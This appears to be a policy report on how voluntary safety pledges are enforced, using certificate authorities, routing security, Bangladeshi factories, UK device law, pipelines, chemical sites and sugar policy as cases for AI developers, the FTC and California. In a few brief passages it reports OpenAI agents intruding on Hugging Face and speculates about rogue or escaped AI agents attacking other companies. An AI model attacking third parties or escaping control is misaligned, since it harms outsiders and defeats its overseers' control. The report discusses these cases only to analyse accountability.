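Public certificate logs make many breaches visible. An authority submits each new certificate to a log that anyone can search and that is designed to expose any attempt to alter or delete an entry. The log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects public certificates that lack one, so an authority cannot secretly issue a certificate that works in Chrome. In 2015, Google found through the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

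After Google found more improperly issued Symantec certificates, it announced that Chrome would stop trusting the company's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017, and Chrome finished removing trust in Symantec's certificates in 2018.

Entrust, another large authority, lost Chrome's trust in 2024. Google's security team cited "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and too little progress after incidents (*Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*), so Entrust was penalised partly for failing to keep its promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improvement. In January 2025, the rival authority Sectigo announced that it had bought Entrust's public certificate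 business.

The penalty worked partly because it was easy to impose. Chrome blocked only new Entrust certificates, from 12 November 2024, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Websites could keep using their existing certificates until they expired, and competitors were eager to sell them new ones. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-offs for later that month, according to DigiCert. All three browser makers used the logs' timestamps to decide which certificates to block, so Entrust could not get round the ban by backdating its certificates.

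Still, Google said it had observed these failures for six years before it acted. Withdrawing trust is such a drastic penalty that a browser maker may tolerate many smaller breaches first. The penalty also gives a few browser makers great power over certificate authorities, which did not choose them as judges. INPO's gradual steps suit small lapses better, though they are easier for a stubborn company to resist.

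### A routing pledge without penalties

The Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, or MANRS, shows what a scheme can achieve with clear rules and measurable conduct but weak enforcement. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which exchange announcements about where to send traffic. The system they use cannot verify these announcements, so a false one, whether accidental or deliberate, can misdirect traffic. The harm usually falls on a network operator's customers, so the operator has less reason to pay for prevention.

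A group of operators started MANRS in 2014. Members must register the routes they announce in a trusted database and filter out false announcements from their customers. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members followed these rules. It used public routing data from May 2022.

Internet providers in the scheme had to register at least 90% of their routes, and 95% of their networks did so. Content and cloud companies had to register all their routes, and 18 of their 21 networks complied.

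Filtering looks almost as good at first, with 83% of member networks fully meeting the rule. But many small networks had no announcements to filter and passed automatically. The two right-hand columns leave these out:

| Size of network | All members | Fully met the rule | Members that passed on announcements | Fully met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 451 | 448 (99%) | 104 | 101 (97%) |
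| Medium | 319 | 212 (66%) | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large | 24 | 0 (0%) | 24 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 794 | 660 (83%) | 435 | 301 (69%) |

None of the 24 large networks, which matter most because they carry other networks' traffic, fully complied. The test was demanding, since a network failed if it passed on a single bad announcement from a customer. In the median large network, only 2.5% of customers' announcements broke the rules. The share was less than 15% for the worst large member and 41% for the worst large non-member.

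Members also registered 58% of their addresses in the most secure type of database, compared with 30% for other networks. Some of this difference is a selection effect. The members' share rose sharply after 2020, when MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies and Amazon and Cloudflare brought in large numbers of registered routes. Du and colleagues planned to compare routing incidents before and after the launch of MANRS, which would test its benefits more directly.

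Companies could also choose which of their networks to enrol. Du and colleagues found 117 organisations that announced at least some of their addresses from networks outside the scheme. Eight of them announced all their addresses this way, so they could advertise their membership even though none of their routes were subject to the rules.

The Internet Society, which hosts MANRS, sent members private monthly reports on their compliance but did not publish the names of those that failed. When Du and colleagues contacted six large companies that had broken the registration rule, five replied. Two had found the cause and later corrected the problem, and the other three began investigating. Two of the people who replied had not known about the monthly reports. A specific complaint from researchers therefore prompted action that routine private reports had not, even without a penalty.

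*Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) reports that 85% of members met both rules by November 2022. That suggests filtering improved slightly, although changes in membership could also explain the difference. MANRS had meanwhile begun planning a stricter tier with audits. In *Call for Working Group Participation*, Robachevsky (2022) hoped that customers would demand this higher standard from their network providers. Operators that failed to meet it would then risk losing business.

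### Contracts for factory safety in Bangladesh

Clothing companies can threaten to stop ordering from their suppliers, but somebody also has to hold the clothing companies to their own promises. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 garment workers, according to an LSE blog post. Western brands responded with two rival schemes. H&M, Primark and other mostly European companies formed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*.

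The Accord and the Alliance both inspected factories and required repairs, and a factory that refused could lose its customers. The main difference was that the Accord was a contract under which the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it did not do its part. The brands controlled the Alliance, and no union could bring such a case against them.

Two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, took two fashion brands to binding arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord, which the brands had joined voluntarily. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win* reported that a tribunal in The Hague ruled unanimously that the cases could go ahead. The brands, whose names remained secret, settled in December 2017 and January 2018. One had to pay $2 million for safety improvements at its suppliers and $300,000 into a fund to support workers.

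It is less clear that arbitration led to more repairs. By late 2018, both schemes reported that their factories had finished roughly nine-tenths of the repairs inspectors had ordered. In a student thesis written while both schemes were running, Hepburn (2017) found significant progress on electrical and fire hazards. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) called the gains in building safety dramatic and credited them largely to the Accord, but also noted substantial delays in completing repairs.

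Average repair rates can mislead because factories joined at different times. Suppose 1,000 factories have each completed 90% of their repairs, and 200 new ones join with only 10% completed. The average falls to about 77%, although no factory has become less safe. A scheme could also raise its average by dropping its worst factories, whose workers might then be in more danger.

Anner's conclusion is plausible, but it is not based on a comparison that could isolate the effect of a binding contract. Brands chose which scheme to join, and both schemes began after the same disaster, when factories faced many other pressures. Comparing the two could at most show what the Accord achieved beyond the Alliance. The similar repair figures suggest that inspections and the threat of lost orders led to much of the repair work under both schemes. Arbitration may have mattered more for making brands pay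 their share and keep their promises once public attention had faded.

### Who could punish an AI developer

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, looks most like INPO. In 2026, the Forum listed a safety research fund, an information-sharing arrangement and working groups on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks. Through its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. This resembles the way INPO sets standards and shares experience, and members would need common tests before anyone could rank them. But the Forum's published activities do not include inspecting, scoring or penalising members.

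The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus, and proposes a separate institution to assess whether safety frameworks constrain companies. INPO shows that a body funded by its members can still judge them individually. However, INPO's members would still have to satisfy the NRC if they weakened INPO, whereas AI developers face no comparable licensing authority.

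Insurers could give AI developers a financial reason to improve, as they give communities a reason to enforce building codes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers grade each American community's enforcement of its code and set prices accordingly. But many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, as the title indicates. Armilla, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that some specialist insurers evaluate models before offering cover. It also notes that frontier developers may be able to insure themselves, in which case insurers would have little power over them.

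AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers car insurance as a model. Nearly every US state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers lose money when cars are dangerous and have a reason to pay for honest crash ratings. The same insurers fund the institute that tracked the carmakers' braking pledge. Their interest in accurate ratings depends on that legal requirement, and a similar system for AI would probably need one too.

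Developers need computing power even more than insurance, and few companies can supply the enormous amounts required to train and run a frontier model. A cloud provider could write safety conditions into its contracts and suspend a developer that broke them, much as a browser maker suspends a certificate authority. But the provider would lose revenue from one of its largest customers, and some providers have also invested in the developers they serve. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. Other developers own much of their computing power and could ignore a threat of suspension. None of the joint AI schemes described earlier requires a cloud provider to act.

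Large customers could also penalise AI developers. Loke describes how big pharmaceutical companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers for signs of danger. The pharmaceutical companies bought a lot of DNA and had public reputations to protect, and four manufacturers controlled 80% of the market. Banks, hospitals and government departments could refuse to buy from an AI developer that does not publish its auditor's findings.

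However, customers will mainly demand protection from harm to themselves. AI Frontiers points out that a rogue model might attack another company without hurting either its developer or its user. OpenAI's agents did something similar in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. An OpenAI customer whose own service kept working had little direct reason to leave over it.

Employees can see breaches that outsiders cannot, and developers would find it hard to replace a whole research team. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman returned within days. The threat was a very effective private penalty, but employees used it against a board that was trying to hold its chief executive to account. Many also owned a stake in the company, which would lose value in a long dispute. By late 2026,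 employees had made safety disputes public, as the three researchers fired by OpenAI did when they criticised its agreements with evaluators. But criticism by a few people harms a developer much less than losing most of its staff.

### Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

AI developers depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict regulation for all. But they also compete for the same customers, so a developer might gain many customers if a rival's model caused a scandal. It might also welcome rules that hurt the rival more than itself. In 1979, by contrast, a utility gained few customers when another had an accident, because most American households could not choose their electricity supplier.

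Competition also makes peer inspection harder. A reactor operator can show a visitor from another utility how it maintains a pump without giving away much of commercial value. An AI researcher on loan to a team inspecting a rival could learn which training methods work, which might be worth billions of dollars. An AI version of INPO could use permanent inspectors who are barred from joining a competitor for some years, but it would then have less access than INPO does to people with current experience.

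The small number of frontier developers creates a further problem. INPO can compare dozens of plants that do similar work, and a poor ranking clearly reflects safety. In a ranking of six AI companies, each would have an interest in how its rivals ranked. If members jointly excluded a company, they could also appear to be suppressing competition, so they would need legal advice before punishing anyone.

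INPO also had decades to develop its methods on reactors that changed slowly. Its full reviews are several years apart, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times between them. An AI inspectorate would need to work continuously, more like INPO's monitoring of plant data between visits. Developers could start smaller, for example by giving each other's chief executives the quarterly incident figures suggested earlier. The executives could see which company was falling behind even if the comparison stayed private, but the public would still need another way to find out.

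## What happened when safety schemes moved between voluntary and mandatory

Where private pressure is too weak, a government can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. It can also let a legal duty lapse. Both changes help to show what a law adds, because the companies and the dangers stay much the same. But they rarely isolate the law's effect, since governments often pass safety laws after an attack or a scandal that might have made companies more careful anyway.

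| Case | Change in legal status | Before | After | What else was different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK connected devices | Voluntary code from October 2018, law from 29 April 2024 | 24% of makers had a way to report flaws (2023) | 36% in 2024, 41% in 2025 | The EU was preparing its own law |
| US pipelines | Voluntary guidelines, then binding directives from May 2021 | Operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems had named no critical facility (2018) | No comparable public figure | A major attack had just happened |
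| US chemical sites | Mandatory programme until July 2023, then voluntary help | About 160 inspections and 9,000 names checked a month | None of either | Sites also lost access to a government watchlist |
| UK sugar | Voluntary target for food, levy on soft drinks from April 2018 | 2015 baseline | By 2020, sugar content had fallen by 3.5% in food and 46% in drinks | Sugar is easier to replace in drinks |

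### Connected devices in the UK

The UK government published its voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, speakers and toys, on 14 October 2018, seven months after a first draft, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes its response to the consultation on regulatory proposals*. The code contained 13 guidelines. BetaNews reported pledges from HP and Centrica Hive at the launch, but other companies were slow to follow. In July 2020, the government still saw "significant shortcomings" in products on the market, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In the UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things*, ministers said they were moving to a law because some manufacturers would not take responsibility for security before their products reached customers.

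The law covers three subjects from the code. According to the UK Government's *Regulations*, companies may no longer use universal or easily guessed passwords, and they must publish how to report security flaws and how long a product will receive security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues.

The best records are on whether device makers give researchers a way to report flaws. The security consultancy Copper Horse has checked this every year since 2018 for makers of popular devices around the world, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results.

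| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share rose by 11.6 percentage points in the year the law took effect, the largest rise in the series, but it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Part of the rise may be a rebound from 2023, when the researchers widened their sample from 332 makers to 446, which lowered the share (Neve and Rogers, 2024, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*). Measured from 2022, the share rose by about 4.2 points a year, slightly less than the 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022, which would suggest that the law did little more than continue an existing trend. But this calculation probably understates the change, because it compares the old sample with a wider one that started from a lower level.

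The content of the policies is better evidence of the law's effect. The law also requires companies to say when they will acknowledge a report and when they will send updates. The number of makers whose policies gave some kind of timetable rose from 42 in 2023 to 97 in 2024 and 136 in 2025, according to Neve and Rogers and the follow-up by Panesar, Neve and colleagues, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026). The number with a reporting route but no timetable hardly changed, at 65, 66 and 63. Nearly all the growth was in the kind of policy the law prescribes, and some of the new policies refer to the UK law directly. The law explains this pattern much better than a general trend towards better security would.

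The researchers also looked at which makers' products large retailers sold in the UK, the EU and the US. This gives a rough comparison group, because only the UK had a law in force.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% (23 of 41) | 73% (55 of 75) | 86% (70 of 81) |
| EU | 57% (38 of 67) | 61% (43 of 70) | 77% (58 of 75) |
| US | 38% (22 of 58) | 45% (29 of 64) | 78% (35 of 45) |

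Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose by 17 points at UK retailers, 5 at EU retailers and 7 at US retailers. The UK rise was about 12 points larger than the EU rise and about 10 points larger than the US rise. The law might explain the difference, but the samples are so small that it could also be due to chance.

In 2025, the US share jumped by 32 points, although the US had no equivalent law. A company that publishes a policy for British buyers publishes it for Americans too, so some of the UK law's effect could appear in the other two rows. However, the researchers also changed their method and counted at most 15 popular makers at each retailer. Walmart's list shrank from 29 makers to 15, and its share rose from 28% to 73%. The jump may partly come from dropping less popular makers.

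*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), suggests that many manufacturers were still not fully following the voluntary code when the law came in. Of those surveyed, 58% had a public contact for reporting security problems for all their products, 52% met the password requirement for all of them, and only 27% met the requirement on update information for all of them. The true figures were probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 companies on the researchers' list took part, and some of the others declined for fear of the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. When the researchers checked the public information of 70 companies, they found evidence of a reporting route at only about a third.

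It is also unclear whether companies expect punishment. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law, but its list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety and none for device security. The office may have settled cases privately. If it rarely penalises anyone, much of the improvement came from companies that obey a law once it exists, and the remaining 59% of makers worldwide may be harder to influence.

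### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for the security of US pipelines. A 2001 law allowed it to issue binding rules, and a 2007 law required it to issue them for pipelines if it judged them appropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines instead. The industry argued that binding rules were unnecessary because operators already had effective security programmes.

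GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that all ten pipeline operators its auditors interviewed had implemented the TSA security guidelines they considered applicable. But the guidelines also let operators decide which of their own facilities are critical, and operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified none. GAO thought vague criteria might be partly responsible. Operators also had little reason to identify critical facilities, because these needed stronger protection and were the main targets of TSA's voluntary inspections.

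TSA could not easily have corrected this. Its pipeline branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in 2013 and one in 2014, and E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports* put the number at six in 2018. For five years, the branch had not recorded whether companies followed the recommendations from its reviews of their security policies, so TSA could not show whether the reviews were reducing risk. Large electricity companies, by contrast, had been subject to binding cybersecurity standards since 2008.

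On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which shut down its main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Colonial's chief executive later told Congress that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company had also put off a voluntary TSA review of its cyber defences. Nobody can know whether that review would have found the account, but a mandatory inspection would have been harder to postpone.

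TSA issued its first binding directive about three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 required specific technical measures. Operators objected that some of these did not suit pipeline equipment, and in July 2022 TSA began setting required outcomes instead and let companies propose how to achieve them. It renewed the directives each year and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

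There is much less evidence from after the directives than from before them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many operators complied, or repeated GAO's 2018 measurements. The directives clearly changed what operators had to do and gave TSA something to enforce. But the attack, which caused queues for petrol on the East Coast, would have persuaded many operators to improve their passwords anyway, so even a high compliance rate would not show how much of the improvement was due to the directives.

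### When the law on chemical sites lapsed

In the chemical industry, the change was from mandatory to voluntary. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them and follow a security plan. CISA, the agency behind the Secure by Design pledge, inspected the sites. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because the Senate had not passed an extension. This case is a better test than most because neither an accident nor an improvement in security caused the change.

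CISA lost the power to enforce the rules, inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals as soon as the standards expired, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. Until then, it had averaged 160 inspections a month across about 3,200 high-risk sites, enough to visit each one roughly every 20 months. After the expiry, companies could drop security measures they found unnecessary or too expensive, unless another federal rule required them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*.

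CISA still offered free advice through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that CISA's roughly 100 inspectors turned to that work, so the programme did not lack staff. CISA nevertheless said ChemLock was no substitute, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks*.

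Before the US chemical anti-terrorism programme lapsed, CISA checked about 300 new names a day against the government's terrorist watchlist before those people got access to dangerous chemicals. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that 54,000 people would have gained access without this check by 28 January 2024. That figure is an estimate, equal to the old daily rate multiplied by about 180 days, rather than a count of actual people. Companies could still run ordinary background checks on them.

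CISA also argued that it would probably have identified a suspected terrorist during the first four months of the lapse, because the checks had previously found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties. But the checks began in late 2015, and ten cases spread evenly over about seven and a half years would average 0.44 every four months, which gives only about a 36% chance of at least one. The chance would be higher if most of the cases came after 2019, when CISA extended the checks to more sites, but it would still be closer to 50% than to certainty.

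HSToday carried a similar estimate that hundreds of security gaps had gone unidentified. This may well be right, but it too is based on past inspections. Nobody appears to have measured how security at the sites changed, because the inspections that would have measured it had stopped. Some sites may have kept every camera and guard, while others may have cut back. CISA's estimates need some caution because it had an interest in recovering its programme, although the chemical industry also warned of the risks.

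The lapse also ended a service that even willing companies could not replace. Only the government could check new employees' names against its watchlist, and CISA closed the portal through which companies submitted names. Because this service ended on the same day as the legal duties, the case does not show the effect of removing the duties alone. Congress could in principle have let the duties expire and kept the checks available to companies that wanted them.

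### A voluntary target for food and a levy on drinks

UK sugar policy allows a comparison between a voluntary target and a mandatory levy from the same period. In 2016, the government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contributed most to children's sugar intake, such as cereals, yogurts, biscuits and chocolate. Companies that missed the target would face no financial penalty. That year it also announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, to start in April 2018.

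The government's final progress report, published in 2022 by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, gives the results for retailers' and manufacturers' own brands. Between 2015 and 2020, the sales-weighted average sugar content fell by 3.5% in the food and by 46% in the drinks covered by the levy.

The levy's design explains some of this difference. At the original rates, a producer paid 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams and nothing below that. A 330-millilitre can with 10 grams per 100 millilitres cost the producer about 8 pence in tax, and cutting the sugar to just under 5 grams removed the whole charge. Companies could keep their old recipes, but they knew how much tax they would owe. The tax office collected the money on every taxable can, so p and q in the earlier formula were both close to 1.

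Many companies cut the sugar in their drinks before the UK soft drinks levy took effect. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough and colleagues, 2020) estimated that if earlier trends had continued, 49% of the affected drinks would have been above the levy's threshold of 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml in February 2019. The actual figure was 15%, and much of the fall came between the announcement and the start of the levy.

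But sugar is easier to replace in drinks than in many foods, regardless of the law. A drinks company can use sweeteners that customers already accept in diet drinks. In a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk, texture and colour, and a chocolate maker who removes it may have to add fat, which saves few calories. The results within the voluntary programme fit this explanation. Sugar in breakfast cereals and yogurts fell by more than 10%, while in chocolate it barely changed, although all three had the same target and none faced penalties.

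Milk-based drinks are a more useful comparison because they were exempt from the levy and had only a voluntary target. The sugar in pre-packed milk-based drinks fell by about 30%, which is closer to the 46% for taxed drinks than to the 3.5% for food. This suggests that much of the gap between taxed drinks and food comes from differences between the products rather than from the levy. However, producers of milk-based drinks also had a tax to avoid, because the government had said it would review the exemption in 2020 if they made too little progress.

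### When the threat of a law works

The milk producers faced a regulatory threat, because the government might pass a law if they did too little voluntarily. Such a threat is weak when each company has little influence over whether the government passes the law. Suppose a safety practice costs a company £100,000 and a law would cost it a further £1 million. If adopting the practice lowers the chance of a law by 2 percentage points, the company saves an expected £20,000 and is better off waiting. A company large enough to lower the chance by 20 points would save an expected £200,000 and would be better off adopting the practice.

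Once a government has announced a rule and a date, a company can neither stop the law by behaving well nor avoid its cost by waiting. Soft-drink producers were in this position from 2016, and device makers from 2023 at the latest. Pipeline operators had faced a formal threat of regulation since 2001, but it had no date, and for one year only one member of staff was assigned to it, so they could reasonably assume that nothing would happen.

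A threat can also produce promises that companies do not carry out. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial sites subject to clean-air law between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which lowers fines for self-reported violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these sites went on to comply better.

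Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had poor compliance records or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. One explanation is that managers feel more committed to a promise they volunteer than to one they make to get rid of the regulator. A selection effect could produce the same pattern, since companies that sign only when threatened may have been less willing from the start.

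The drinks levy is consistent with this finding, even though companies responded to a very explicit threat by removing a great deal of sugar. The levy depended on the sugar in the drink, which a laboratory can measure. A company's promise to police itself concerns its internal conduct, which is harder for the government to observe, so a manager can sign it and change nothing. Threats push companies to produce whatever the government checks, so they work well when the government checks what it actually wants.

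In device security, British officials can easily see whether a company has published a policy for reporting flaws, but not whether anyone reads the reports. Panesar and colleagues write that the barbecue maker Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of laws like the UK's. On the platform that handles its reports, Weber met the recommended response times in only 33% of cases, and the fitness company Peloton did so in 11%. These slow responses are consistent with companies adopting policies only to meet a legal deadline, but some flaws take a long time to investigate, and two companies are weak evidence about the rest.

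Pipelines lacked the kind of surveillance that Short and Toffel found helpful, and TSA's guidelines had correspondingly little force. At chemical sites, surveillance ended altogether. If Short and Toffel's finding applies there, some companies will have kept up their security while others, especially those with poor records, will have let it slip, but nobody can test this without inspections.

A threat of regulation tied to the White House Accord's current milestones would probably lead AI developers to set up teams, hire auditors and announce processes, because outsiders can see these. It might do little to improve the controls. Like the threat that pipeline operators ignored, the Accord's suggestion that its steps may eventually become law has no date.

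### The case for staying voluntary

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that governments can agree voluntary AI schemes quickly, companies can adapt them, and both can learn what works before anyone writes it into law. Premature rules can block useful technology, he points out, and it is safer to legislate a practice that has already worked voluntarily. He cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later formed the basis of binding rules. He also thinks AI companies' commitments will soon need to become stronger, so his argument supports starting with voluntary schemes more than it supports keeping them.

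The UK device code supports the claim that voluntary schemes are faster to set up. It took seven months from draft to publication, whereas the law took almost five years from the first consultation in May 2019 until it came into force. The carmakers' braking pledge was also meant to be about three years faster than a formal rule. But the pipeline case shows that binding rules can also be quick. TSA acted within three weeks because Congress had given it the power 20 years earlier. The haste caused problems, though, and TSA had to loosen its requirements a year later.

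Voluntary schemes are easy to change but can still go years without revision, which weakens the argument that they are more flexible than law. TSA issued its pipeline guidelines in 2011 and did not revise them until March 2018, four years after the main US cybersecurity framework appeared, and even then it left out parts of that framework. Its binding directives changed substantially within 14 months. Laws can be rigid, however. The UK device law applied to goods already in the supply chain, and manufacturers feared having to scrap stock they could not make compliant. They were also unsure whether the law covered some Bluetooth products and business devices.

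The evidence best supports the claim that voluntary schemes help with learning. The 2018 code became the model for a European technical standard, and the UK Government says it influenced international standards too. When the government legislated, it could choose three requirements from a familiar list, and industry representatives told DSIT's researchers that they liked this gradual approach. They found the requirements on passwords and reporting routes straightforward. The main difficulty was with update periods, the kind of problem a voluntary stage ought to reveal. Only 27% of the surveyed makers had implemented update periods for all products.

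A voluntary period brings this benefit only if someone records what companies do. Copper Horse's yearly counts showed that adoption of reporting policies was rising but would take decades to reach every maker. TSA ran its voluntary programme for longer but learned much less, because it did not follow up on its recommendations.

Some markets may not need a law. Among makers of connected devices for businesses, 44 of 48 had a reporting policy in 2025, although the UK law is aimed at consumer products. Business customers, unlike most consumers, often have security staff who ask for such a policy. The sample is small, and the researchers added no new companies that year, but the UK government also seems to see less urgency in regulating business devices. It plans another voluntary code for them and will consider regulation alongside it, according to techUK's *Government responds to the call for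 views on enterprise connected device security*.

Wildeford worries most that there may not be enough time to learn this way with AI. Device makers had five and a half years between the code and the law, during which badly protected cameras and toys stayed on sale. That delay was tolerable because a hacked camera usually harms a limited number of people. Frontier models change much faster, and some failures might be too serious to accept as lessons. A government that still prefers voluntary commitments could reduce this risk by giving a regulator, in advance, the power to issue binding rules, published conditions for using it, and enough staff to monitor companies while commitments remain voluntary. Congress gave TSA such a power over pipelines, but TSA neglected it.

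## How law turns AI promises into duties

A government can give an AI promise legal force without writing detailed safety rules. It can treat a misleading promise as deception, require a company to follow its own published framework, or impose general duties and let companies meet them by following a voluntary code.

| Route | Main example | Who acts | What they must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
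| Deception law | Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | The FTC | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order first, then fines of over $50,000 per violation for breaking it |
| A law that binds a company to its own framework | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its framework, misled people about following it, or failed to publish or report | Up to $1 million per violation |
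| A code backed by statute | The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission | The company breached a duty in the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show three things:

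1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. Consumers acting reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer's website says that outside experts test every model before release, but they tested only seven of its last ten. The claim is false and easy to understand. The FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim is material, though the developer could argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of outside testing. The case would be stronger if a business customer had asked about testing before signing a contract.

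If a company's website says that outside experts *should* test every model, the company is stating an opinion. The FTC would have to show that the company did not hold that opinion or that readers reasonably took it as a description of what the company does. "We *aim to* have experts test every model" is a claim about intentions, which can be sincere even if the company misses its target. Internal emails showing that nobody ever planned the tests would prove the claim false, but the FTC would first have to obtain them.

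Much of the White House Accord uses this softer wording. House Speaker Mike Johnson also called the Accord a "statement of principles", and Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A signatory could argue in its defence that reasonable consumers who heard these descriptions would not have expected the company to keep every part of the Accord.

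A company that stops keeping a promise but leaves it on its website is misdescribing what it does now. The FTC has used this reasoning against many companies whose privacy policies did not match their conduct. But even a firm promise about the future is not deceptive merely because the company later breaks it, since the company may have meant it at the time.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first breach of Section 5. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated the order. L, the loss from a punished breach, can therefore be much larger for a second breach than for the first.

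The ban on unfair practices applies even when a company has made no promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An attack by an escaped AI agent might qualify, but proving injury to consumers could be difficult if the only victim was another AI company.

### The FTC inquiry

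On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

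Two weeks later the inquiry became more formal. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency confirmed this to CBS News. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. Both would be useful in a deception case, where the FTC has to compare what a company told its customers with what it did. Axios' source said the agency also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

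At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). No charge or settlement appears to have followed by early December, which is not surprising so soon after the subpoenas, since FTC inquiries often take more than a year. It is hard to predict how willing the agency will be to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it.

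### California's case against OpenAI

States have their own consumer protection laws, and on 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or threatens many people.

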